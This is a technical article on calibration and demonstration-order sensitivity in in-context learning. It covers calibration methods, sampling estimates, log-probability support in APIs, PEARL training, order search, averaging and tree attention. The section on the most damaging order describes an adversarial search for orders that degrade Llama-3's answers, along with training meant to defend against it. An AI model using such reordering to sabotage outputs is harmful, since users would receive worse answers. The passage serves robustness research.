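The label probability at the end of one run is only P(c | x, r), where r is the reasoning the model wrote in that run. Suppose a model writes favorable reasoning about a mixed review 60% of the time and then gives Positive a probability of 0.99. The other 40% of the time, it writes unfavorable reasoning and gives Positive a probability of 0.02. The overall probability of Positive is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.02, or about 0.60. If the prior for Positive is 0.618, as in the "N/A" example for GPT-3, the corrected label would be Negative. But a single run gives either 0.99 or 0.02, and dividing by the prior doesn't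 change the label in either case.

The dummy input is also a problem when the model reasons before answering. A model that answers immediately may lean towards Positive on "N/A", while one that reasons first may write that the review is missing and choose a label for that reason. Real reviews don't prompt that reasoning, so the resulting prior may be a poor measure of the model's bias on them. A prior measured without reasoning doesn't fit either, because the model is then answering in a different way. A comparable correction would need averages over many complete runs, for the dummy and for each real input. This argument is based on the formula, not on an experiment, so users should check whether the correction improves the final answers.

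Reasoning may also reduce the bias that correcting for a prior can remove. In Hanna and Feng's test of option order, reasoning nearly eliminated the preference for certain positions, but most of the changes in answer when the options were reordered remained.

### Which models return probabilities

OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. Users give more detail in unofficial posts on the company's developer forum. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes the error to expect from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another writes that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered log-probabilities since o1-preview, the company's first.

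Turning off reasoning may restore log-probabilities. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, the original poster got them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning effort set to "none". However, both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned an empty list of log-probabilities when the request also required a fixed output format. This is inconvenient for classification, where a fixed format is often used to restrict a model to the allowed labels.

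*Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a request to GPT-4.1 nano, a model that answers without reasoning first, and a user confirmed that the request works. The request returns the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Labels outside the top 20 get no reported probability, so a request like this can't supply probabilities for every label in a 77-label task.

In the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini through an OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply confirmed that this interface didn't support them yet. This doesn't show whether Gemini's own interface supports them.

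The two threads on GPT-5.2 were last active in January and March 2026, according to OpenAI's forum index, so later models may behave differently. The safest check is to send a test request with the exact model, reasoning setting and output format the user plans to use.

### Estimating probabilities by sampling

If a model returns only text, a user can run the same prompt N times and count how often each label appears. The share of runs with a given label estimates its probability p, with a standard error of:

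√( p(1 − p) / N )

When a label's true probability is 0.5, estimating it from 100 runs gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 2,500 runs. The temperature should be 1, because a lower setting exaggerates the lead of the more probable label. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two one-token labels will produce the first in 69% of runs.

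Contextual calibration normally takes three runs on dummy inputs plus one run per real input, or 1,003 runs for 1,000 real inputs. Estimating the label probabilities from 100 samples per prompt raises the total to 100,300. Testing all 24 orders of four demonstrations this way would take about 2.4 million runs, and each run includes any reasoning the model writes.

Most of those runs are needed for the individual inputs rather than the prior. One run on each of 1,000 inputs estimates the batch's average label probabilities with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. But applying the correction also requires a probability for every input. The user can save runs by stopping early when the answer is clear. If the threshold for Positive is 0.618, an input exactly at the threshold would produce ten Positives in a row less than 1% of the time, so ten out of ten is usually enough to accept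 Positive.

Log-odds are harder to estimate than probabilities because a label may never appear in the sampled outputs. If a label is absent from 100 runs, its estimated log-odds are infinite, even though its true probability could be as high as about 3%. Adding 0.5 to each label's count keeps the estimate finite, but it remains imprecise for inputs that almost always get the same label.

### Demonstrations that contain reasoning

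Order effects can also be larger in tasks where label-based corrections don't apply. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared classification with mathematics and questions about detective novels, using up to 128 demonstrations. The classification demonstrations contained an input and a label, while the others also contained worked reasoning. For each set of demonstrations, the researchers tried five random orders and calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across them.

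On classification, the spread stayed low with many demonstrations. On reasoning tasks, it grew as they added more, both for Qwen2.5-14B, which answers directly, and for Qwen3-14B, which reasons first. They then repeated the reasoning tests with a new set of demonstrations. These are the standard deviations in percentage points:

| Model and task | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
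| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

The last column is for 128 demonstrations in number theory and 90 in geometry. The spread grew for Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B, but not for Qwen3-14B. Llama's spread was much larger and rose unevenly.

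Chung and colleagues conclude that the same trends persist, but the increases for the Qwen models are weak evidence on their own. With five orders, a measured standard deviation of 1.0 is compatible with a true value between about 0.6 and 2.9. The figures also include any variation between repeated runs of the same order. Because the two groups differ in their tasks as well as their demonstrations, the comparison can't show that the written reasoning causes the order effect.

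Another test shows that the demonstrations' reasoning can affect the model's accuracy. The researchers replaced the reasoning in every demonstration with the reasoning from the first, keeping the questions and answers. With 128 geometry demonstrations, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 70.6%, but with 16 it didn't fall.

When the demonstrations used reasoning that Llama itself had written, Llama's spread fell to between 0.72 and 1.62 points and its accuracy rose from 22–33% to about 36%, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen solutions with wrong final answers. They suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily.

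Another proposed method arranges demonstrations so that the subject matter changes gradually. With 64 geometry demonstrations, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75.4% to 80.8%, but with 128 the gain was only 0.2 points.

### Calibration inside a diffusion model

Because diffusion models fill in masked positions step by step, a correction can act on the final label scores or during generation. Guo and Yuan tried both. For the scores, they read the two label probabilities from a single pass through the model, with eight demonstrations in the prompt. In a follow-up, they used four-class news topics and added two more diffusion models, with various sets of label words and numbers of demonstrations. The table shows how many collapsed combinations each correction rebalanced:

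| Correction to the scores | Two labels | Four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 16 of 45 | 49 of 894 |
| Batch calibration | 45 of 45 | 824 of 894 |

These counts include the ordinary left-to-right models, and a rebalanced combination isn't necessarily accurate.

In the most severe two-label cases, the dummy inputs always showed the correct direction of the bias but often underestimated its size. Suppose the average log-odds are 6 for real inputs and 2.4 for the dummies, or 40% of the real average. Subtracting 2.4 leaves an average of 3.6, so nearly every input may keep the same label. In the severe cases, contextual calibration never succeeded when this percentage was below 55%, and it succeeded in four of five cases when the percentage was 80% or more.

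For generation, Guo and Yuan added the contextual correction to the two label scores before each step that selects which positions to mask again. They tested three diffusion models in 96 conditions, not all of which had collapsed, and counted four repairs. Two were clear successes on film reviews, where the share of "positive" answers fell from 88.5% to 51% for LLaDA-Base and from 90% to 50% for LLaDA-Instruct. The other two, both for iLLaDA, were partial. With "easy" and "hard" as labels, its share of "easy" answers fell from 96% to 76.5%, and with "safe" and "unsafe", its share of "safe" answers rose from zero to at most 25.5%.

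The correction could also make results worse. In one condition, it lowered LLaDA-Base's share of "safe" answers from 59.5% to 22.5%. In another, it raised the share of answers that matched neither label from 1% to 23%.

This is a poor result for calibrating generation, but a poor estimate of the bias may partly explain it. When applied to the scores of the same three models, contextual calibration had rebalanced only 6 of 26 collapsed combinations. Guo and Yuan didn't inject the batch average, which had been much more successful, so their test doesn't show whether a better offset would work during generation.

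The label scores can also differ from what a model writes. In 88% of 1,502 conditions, the share of positive labels differed by less than 10 percentage points between the single pass and the generated answers. But LLaDA-Instruct, with "true" and "false" as labels, wrote "true" for 69% to 99% of inputs while its single-pass scores were 65% to 94% accurate. In the four-class test, the two Dream models never wrote any of the four labels when given 12 or more demonstrations, yet batch calibration rebalanced 98% of their collapsed scores. A correction can therefore look successful on the scores even when the written answers are unusable.

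### Adjusting the prompt instead of the output

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, avoid the need for a label set by changing the model's input. The words of the prompt stay the same, but the method adjusts their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. It looks for embeddings that make the model more confident in the answers already given in the demonstrations:

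1. Run the prompt once and record the probability of every token in the demonstrated answers.
2. Combine these probabilities into a score, f.
3. Add small random changes to the demonstrations' embeddings, 8 or 16 times, and measure how f changes.
4. Move the embeddings in the direction that these trials suggest will raise f.
5. Repeat until f stops improving, then generate the answer with the best embeddings.

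The score is:

f = 0.6 · C + 0.3 · R + 0.1 · G

C is the average confidence in the demonstrated answers, where an answer's confidence is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. R is the 10th percentile of all these token probabilities, so it penalizes answers that contain very improbable tokens. G rewards increases in confidence from one demonstration to the next.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested the method on 2,040 questions from ICLEval, a benchmark that replaces facts with random strings so that a model has to rely on its prompt. Three quarters of the questions have free-form answers. Average accuracy over twelve tasks rose from 67% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 65% to 72% for Qwen3-4B, and from 45% to 48% for Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy didn't fall on any task for any model. The gains came from tasks that require finding a rule, such as removing duplicates from a list, where Qwen3-4B improved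 from 70% to 85%. Accuracy didn't change on tasks that only require copying text.

Contextual calibration was possible on only two of the tasks. On one, checking for duplicates, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 69% to 60%, while the new method raised it to 76%. Greater confidence in the demonstrations doesn't always produce better answers. On the same task, Qwen3-4B's score f rose substantially, but its accuracy improved by only about two points.

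The method requires control over the input embeddings and access to the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens, so it mainly suits open models. It took 10 to 60 seconds per question. For Llama, it averaged 48 steps of 17 passes each, or about 800 passes through the model. The benchmark uses new demonstrations for every question, but with a fixed prompt, a user should be able to adjust the embeddings once and reuse them, because the score depends only on the demonstrations.

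Saglam and Kalogerias measured accuracy with the demonstrations in their given order, not how many answers change when the demonstrations are reordered. G depends on the order, so two different orders can also lead to different adjustments.

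## Removing order dependence by averaging, training or attention

An offset can't prevent prediction flips that occur because the model ranks inputs differently under different demonstration orders. To remove those flips too, a user can keep to one order, average over several, retrain the model or change how it attends to the prompt. The benefit depends partly on how much a bad order can hurt performance.

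### The most damaging order

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, searched for the worst order of the same demonstrations for each input. They gave Llama-3-8B two to six demonstrations from a dialogue task and a question-answering task, with 100 test inputs each, and tried every order. With six demonstrations, that takes 720 runs per input. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a sequence of words matches a reference answer. If μᵢ is the average score for input i over all orders and ωᵢ is the lowest, the attack succeeds on that input when

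(μᵢ − ωᵢ) / μᵢ ≥ δ

The success rate is the share of inputs that meet this condition. With δ at 50%, an input with an average score of 60 counts as a success if some order scores 30 or less. The search succeeded on over 50% of the inputs in one task and over 80% in the other. A small network that learned to propose harmful orders without trying them all came close to these rates.

The search picks a different order for each input, so no single prompt lowers performance this much across a whole dataset. The search also requires the reference answer, and the network takes it as part of its input, but a real attacker may not have it. A low ROUGE-L score on a free-form answer can also reflect different wording rather than a mistake.

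Chen and colleagues also found that adding demonstrations usually raised average performance but could lower the worst case. Part of that drop is automatic, because more demonstrations can be arranged in more orders. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right under each order, independently of the others. It would be right under both orders of two demonstrations 81% of the time, but under all 24 orders of four demonstrations only 8% of the time. A real model's results under different orders aren't independent, so the actual effect is smaller.

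### Training against bad orders

According to Chen and colleagues, existing remedies rely mostly on post-processing and don't make the model itself more robust. This is true of calibration by definition, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Calibrated answers could still be more stable than uncorrected ones, but the study compares only methods that change the training, so it doesn't test this. Calibration would have been possible on two of the four test tasks, the multiple-choice CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

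Chen and colleagues also object that calibration is hard to apply to generated text and that it adds computation to every call. The second objection is weaker, because contextual calibration needs its dummy runs only once per prompt.

Their method, PEARL, trains the language model on difficult orders that a second network picks:

1. The second network reads the n demonstrations, the input and the correct answer, and fills an n × n table with scores for possible rearrangements.
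2. It rescales the rows and columns repeatedly until each sums to one, then adds random noise and sharpens the table until it represents a single order.
3. The language model answers with the demonstrations in that order.
4. Training adjusts the second network to increase the language model's loss (its error on the correct answer) and the language model to reduce it.

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the average loss over the orders that happen to be in the training data. PEARL solves a minimax problem instead:

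min_θ max_φ L(θ, φ)

Here θ stands for the language model's weights, φ for the second network's weights, and L for the loss under the orders the second network proposes. A further penalty keeps the second network from blending demonstrations instead of reordering them. After training, the user discards the second network, so each answer takes one ordinary call to the language model.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,950 examples from 13 tasks and tested it on four other tasks. The table compares PEARL with ordinary fine-tuning and with fine-tuning that shuffles the demonstrations at random. Scores are averages over the four test tasks.

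| Demonstrations | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst order | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, worst order | PEARL, average | PEARL, worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 48.6 | 62.9 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 56.1 | 39.7 | 63.1 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 57.7 | 31.8 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

With four demonstrations, PEARL raised the worst-case score by 9.0 points and the average by 3.4, while random shuffling barely changed the worst case. But PEARL still left a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case performance, down from 29.1.

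Training used only five demonstrations, but the gains carried over to longer prompts. With 64 demonstrations, the worst-case score was 28.2, compared with 20.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. The "up to 40%" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to low scores like these. The largest relative gain was with eight demonstrations, where the worst-case score rose from 21.3 to 29.7.

PEARL came much closer to removing the gap in a simpler experiment, in which a small transformer learned from scratch to infer linear functions from examples. With five examples, ordinary training gave an average error of 1.28 and a worst-case error of 5.03. PEARL reduced these to 0.87 and 1.33. The small transformer trained for 500,000 steps on one type of problem, whereas Llama-3 was fine-tuned for only 246, so longer training might help Llama-3 too.

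### Choosing one order

A user can also search for a good order without changing the model. Lu and colleagues' entropy method needs no labels and ranks orders higher when they produce more balanced predictions. With four demonstrations and one generated text per order, the ranking takes 24 generations and 576 classifications. Ten demonstrations have 3,628,800 possible orders, so the user can rank only a sample.

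Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, use labeled data to learn which orders work well. Each demonstration has a weight, and the method fills the positions one at a time, choosing among the remaining demonstrations with probabilities proportional to their weights. If three demonstrations have weights 2, 1 and 1, the order 1, 2, 3 has a probability of 2/4 × 1/2, or 1/4, while the order 2, 3, 1 has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3, or 1/12. The search works as follows:

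1. Start with equal weights and sample a batch of orders.
2. Measure the accuracy of each order on labeled training inputs.
3. Keep the best 20% and change the weights to make those orders more likely.
4. Repeat, then sample final candidates and choose the best on separate validation data.

A single set of weights can't represent a preference such as "if demonstration 1 comes first, demonstration 3 should follow", so one version of the method learns a mixture of four sets. The table compares its average accuracy, in percent, over five classification tasks with that of three alternatives. Random search tries as many orders as the learned method.

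| Order | Qwen2.5-7B, 4 demonstrations | Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | Llama-3.1-8B, 4 | Llama-3.1-8B, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2 | 73.4 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| Entropy method | 71.2 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 74.7 |
| Best from random search | 73.6 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 77.0 |
| Learned, four sets of weights | 74.1 | 76.5 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

With four demonstrations, random search gets more than four fifths of the learned method's gain, because there are only 24 orders to try. The learned method has a clearer advantage with 16 demonstrations. It also works for free-form answers. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it raised Qwen's accuracy with four demonstrations from 35.5% to 40.9%, while random search reached 36.1%.

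The weak results for the entropy method may not reflect Lu and colleagues' original version. Batorski and Swoboda describe the method as favoring orders that make the model consistently confident, whereas the original favors orders that spread the predicted labels evenly. An order that makes the model confidently give every input the same label would score well under their description but poorly under the original. If their code follows their description, the table doesn't test the original method.

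Choosing a demonstration order takes many model calls at first, but afterwards each input needs only one. The chosen order raises accuracy but does not make the model less sensitive to order, and the user has to repeat the search for each task.

### Averaging over orders

Averaging uses several orders for every input. If p_k(c | x) is the probability of label c under order k, the average over m orders is:

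p̄(c | x) = (1/m) Σ_k p_k(c | x)

Unlike an offset, averaging over orders also reduces the interactions, because an order that raises a review's log-odds partly cancels one that lowers them. In the earlier example of four reviews, two still changed label between the two orders after exact calibration. Averaging the original log-odds over both orders gives 2.0, 0.1, −0.1 and −2.0, which classifies all four reviews correctly.

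Averaging probabilities over demonstration orders can't remove a bias that all the orders share. If three of four demonstrations are labeled Positive, reordering them doesn't change that majority, so majority label bias can survive. A user may then need to calibrate the averaged probabilities as well.

The table shows how many calls each input takes and whether the result is exactly the same for every order in which the items arrive:

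| Prompts used | Calls, 4 items | Calls, 10 items | Exactly invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight random orders | 8 | 8 | No |
| All rotations of the given order | 4 | 10 | No |
| All possible orders | 24 | 3,628,800 | Yes |
| One order, after sorting the items | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Averaging over all orders gives the same result whatever order the items arrive in, because the set of prompts is always the same. Averaging only over rotations can still depend on the arrival order. The rotations of ABCD are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, but if the items arrive as ABDC, the rotations are four different prompts. The 24 orders of four items form six such groups, and the orders of ten items form 362,880 groups. If the orders are sampled at random, a new draw can also change the answer.

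The full average is therefore the only one of these three that is exactly invariant. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) point out that an average over fewer orders can also be made invariant by generating those orders from a canonical listing of the items, such as alphabetical order. The system then builds the same prompts however the items arrive. Sorting alone also achieves this, as the last row shows, but accuracy then depends on how well that one order works. Averaging over several orders reduces that dependence.

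### Eight methods for option order

Liu and colleagues at Cornell University compared eight ways of reducing sensitivity to option order. They studied decision models, which return a probability for each listed option in a single pass instead of writing an answer. One of these models is Jev, the judge in Yamamoto and Kuroki's experiment.

Their main measures are average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and the difference between the two, which they call the accuracy drop. They also report a pairwise flip rate, the chance that two of the tested orders give different answers. This is lower than the flip rate used so far, which counts every input whose answer changes at least once. In the earlier example of eight film reviews under three orders, the answer changed for five reviews. For each of those five, two of the three pairs of orders gave different answers, so the pairwise rate is 5/8 × 2/3,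 or about 42%, instead of 62.5%.

All ten existing models in the study lost accuracy in the worst case. On MMLU-Pro, they lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy. The loss also depended heavily on the number of options. On CLINC150, which has 151 types of user request, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case with four options, but only 44.2% with all 151.

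The test itself accounts for part of that fall. Liu and colleagues ran each question in as many orders as it had options, so that each option appeared once in every position. A model therefore had to be right in all four orders when there were four options, and in all 151 when there were 151. Between any two orders of the full list, answers differed on only 13.5% of questions.

The method is too lenient when there are few options. With four options, it tries only four of the 24 possible orders, and testing all 24 lowered worst-case accuracy by a further 2.3 to 5.3 points for two models.

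To compare the remedies fairly, Liu and colleagues built them all on one baseline, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned on 891,107 examples. These are averages over seven datasets and three training runs, in percent or percentage points:

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop | Pairwise flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| PriDe | 67.9 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
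| Separate temperature for each position | 68.0 | 10.4 | 12.6 |
| Training on shuffled options, 2 passes | 68.6 | 9.8 | 11.6 |
| Training on shuffled options, 4 passes | 67.7 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Average of 2 random orders | 68.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Average of 4 random orders | 68.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Average of 8 random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Shortlist, then rotations | 68.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate encoding | 60.5 | 0 | 0 |
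| Tree attention without retraining | 66.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree attention with training | 67.9 | 0 | 0 |

The eighth method, averaging over all rotations, is missing because it was too expensive to run on the two datasets with the most options.

Neither calibration method reduced the accuracy drop. PriDe did the most harm on datasets with many options, probably because its estimates were noisy. On CLINC150, it estimated preferences for 151 positions from only ten questions (5% of 200), and the drop rose from 10.7 to 16.9 points. On MMLU, which has four options, the drop hardly changed, from 9.1 to 9.3 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the baseline's sensitivity is specific to individual questions, so a correction for each position can't remove it.

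Calibration may still help other models. The baseline's training data had the right answer equally often in each position, which probably left it with little general preference for any position to correct. A model that strongly favors option A would have more to gain. The comparison also covers only the positions of options, not corrections for the labels of demonstrations.

Training on shuffled options helped only slightly, apparently because repeating the data causes overfitting that offsets much of the benefit. After four passes over the data, accuracy dropped by 9.5 points with shuffling, compared with 14.2 points in a control that kept the options in a fixed order.

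Each doubling of the number of random orders cut the drop by about 30%, as expected if the effects of different orders were independent, because the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of terms. At that rate, reducing the drop to one point would take about 100 orders. On MMLU, with four options, rotations left a drop of 2.5 points, compared with 4.3 for the same number of random orders. Rotations lost this advantage on the longer lists in MMLU-Pro, where ten rotations left a drop of 8.7 points and eight random orders left 7.8, perhaps because rotation mostly keeps the same options next to each other.

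The shortlist method first asks the model about each option on its own and keeps the likely ones. It then averages over rotations of that shortlist, always starting from the same arrangement, so the original order has no effect. Separate encoding processes every option without the question, which makes it invariant to option order but inaccurate, especially on questions such as "Which of these is NOT…", where it scored 44.4% compared with 68.0% for the baseline.

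Tree attention, which lets each option attend to the question but not to the other options, scored 68.1% on those questions. Without retraining, it lowered average accuracy over the seven datasets by 1.1 points but raised worst-case accuracy from 57.5% to 66.8%. With training, its average accuracy matched the baseline's.

It was also the fastest of the invariant methods. The table shows the median time per question in milliseconds on one graphics card, an RTX A6000:

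| Method | 10 options | 151 options | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.5 | 41.0 | 413 |
| Average of 8 random orders | 81.3 | 268 | 3,335 |
| Average of all rotations | 90.2 | 4,785 | 1,691 |
| Shortlist, then rotations | 138 | 2,768 | 4,172 |
| Separate encoding | 39.2 | 170 | 2,783 |
| Tree attention | 38.7 | 44.3 | 598 |

Repeated timings of short questions varied by up to 30%, so the small differences between tree attention and the baseline on those questions mean little. On long documents, tree attention took 45% longer than the baseline to process a single question, but it processed as many questions per second in batches. Each training step took about 20% longer with tree attention.

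### How the attention mask works

An ordinary model reads the options as one continuous text, so a later option's vectors can depend on the earlier options. Tree attention treats them as parallel branches that all continue from the question:

1. The model processes the question as usual.
2. Each token of an option can attend to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option, but not to other options.
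3. Every option starts at the same position number, directly after the question.
4. A final read-out token, placed after the longest option, attends to the question and all the options.
5. The model scores each option by comparing the read-out token's vector with the vector at the end of that option.

Take the question "Which is a star?" with the options "Mars" and "Alpha Centauri", and count each word as one token. The question occupies positions 1 to 4. Besides itself, each later token has access to the following:

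| Token | Position, ordinary | Access, ordinary | Position, tree | Access, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 5 | Question | 5 | Question |
| Alpha | 6 | Question, Mars | 5 | Question |
| Centauri | 7 | Question, Mars, Alpha | 6 | Question, Alpha |
| Read-out | 8 | Everything | 7 | Everything |

If "Alpha Centauri" comes first, the ordinary columns change. "Mars" moves to position 7 and can now attend to "Alpha" and "Centauri". The tree columns stay the same, so each token enters the first layer with the same vector and position under both orders, and attention averages over the same set of tokens. Every layer's output is therefore the same too. The read-out token attends to all the options, but its weighted average doesn't depend on their order.

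Both changes are necessary. The mask alone would leave the options with different position numbers, and shared positions alone would leave later options dependent on earlier ones. Labeling the options A, B and C in input order would also reintroduce order dependence, because each option's text would change with its place. Liu and colleagues avoid this by scoring the options directly.

The invariance holds fully only in exact arithmetic. At the low numerical precision that Liu and colleagues used, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, which can change the answer when the top two candidates score almost equally. This happened for at most 0.06% of pairs of orders, and at higher precision no answers changed.

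### From options to demonstrations

The same mask could make a prompt invariant to the order of its demonstrations. Each branch would contain one demonstration's input and label, and all branches would start at the same position after the instructions. The new input would start after the longest branch's last position and attend to all branches. The label probabilities would then be identical for every demonstration order, by the same argument as for options.

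Calibration would still be useful, because order invariance doesn't remove label bias. A prompt with three Positive demonstrations and one Negative could still favor Positive, but the same offset would now fit every order, so the user would need to estimate it only once.

The user needs an open model, or at least control over the model's attention mask and position numbers. The program also needs the start and end of each demonstration. Standard training never places several texts at the same positions, so the model may need fine-tuning.

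The loss of accuracy could also be larger than for options, because demonstrations define a task together. With the mask, the model can't use one demonstration to interpret another, and can combine them only when it processes the new input. That may be enough for simple classification, because the model can still match the new input to each demonstration, which is how Yu and Ananiadou hypothesize that it works. But the 1.1-point loss comes from a model that Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned to choose between options, so it is not an estimate for demonstrations.

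Structured prompting (2022) and parallel context windows (2023), both cited by Liu and colleagues, process demonstrations in independent blocks after a shared beginning. They are meant to fit more demonstrations into a prompt, not to make results more stable. If a block contains several demonstrations, their order can still matter.

Batch-ICL (2024) is designed to remove order dependence. Chen and colleagues describe it as replacing a single prompt containing n demonstrations with n separate predictions, each based on one demonstration, and then combining them. If the combination treats all n predictions equally, their order can't affect the result. The method needs about one pass per demonstration. They write that this works for classification but harms generated text. A single demonstration also gives the model less to learn from and can make it repeat that demonstration's label, as GPT-3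 often did on DBPedia. Combining the predictions should cancel some of that bias if the demonstrations include equal numbers of each class.

### A stable system and a stable model

Sorting the demonstrations makes a system completely stable against reordering, since every arrangement produces the same prompt. But the model can still be as sensitive to order as before. A different sorting rule might change many answers, and so might an added demonstration that moves the others to new positions. Using a fixed order has the same limitation.

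A provider could defeat the attack that Chen and colleagues describe by sorting the demonstrations before running the model, because the attacker's order would then have no effect. But providers usually receive a prompt as text and may not be able to tell where each demonstration begins. Training with PEARL changes the model's weights, so it works on any prompt, but the protection is only partial. Tree attention protects completely against reordering, even with unchanged weights, but it requires the boundaries between demonstrations.

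Worst-case accuracy also matters less if the user controls the order. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with tree attention and compared it with d3-mini, an existing order-sensitive decision model with 4.5 billion parameters. The tree-attention model scored 74.3% under every order, while d3-mini averaged 78.9% and answered 72.7% of questions correctly under all the tested orders. The models differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tree attention. But a user who can fix the order in advance would probably get more correct answers from d3-mini, while one whose options arrive in an order set by others may prefer the tree-attention model.

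A user can test the whole system by shuffling the items before any sorting or averaging, or test just the model by shuffling them afterwards, in the prompt it receives. A system that sorts its demonstrations will have a flip rate of zero in the first test, apart from noise, so only the second test measures how much its answers depend on the chosen order.
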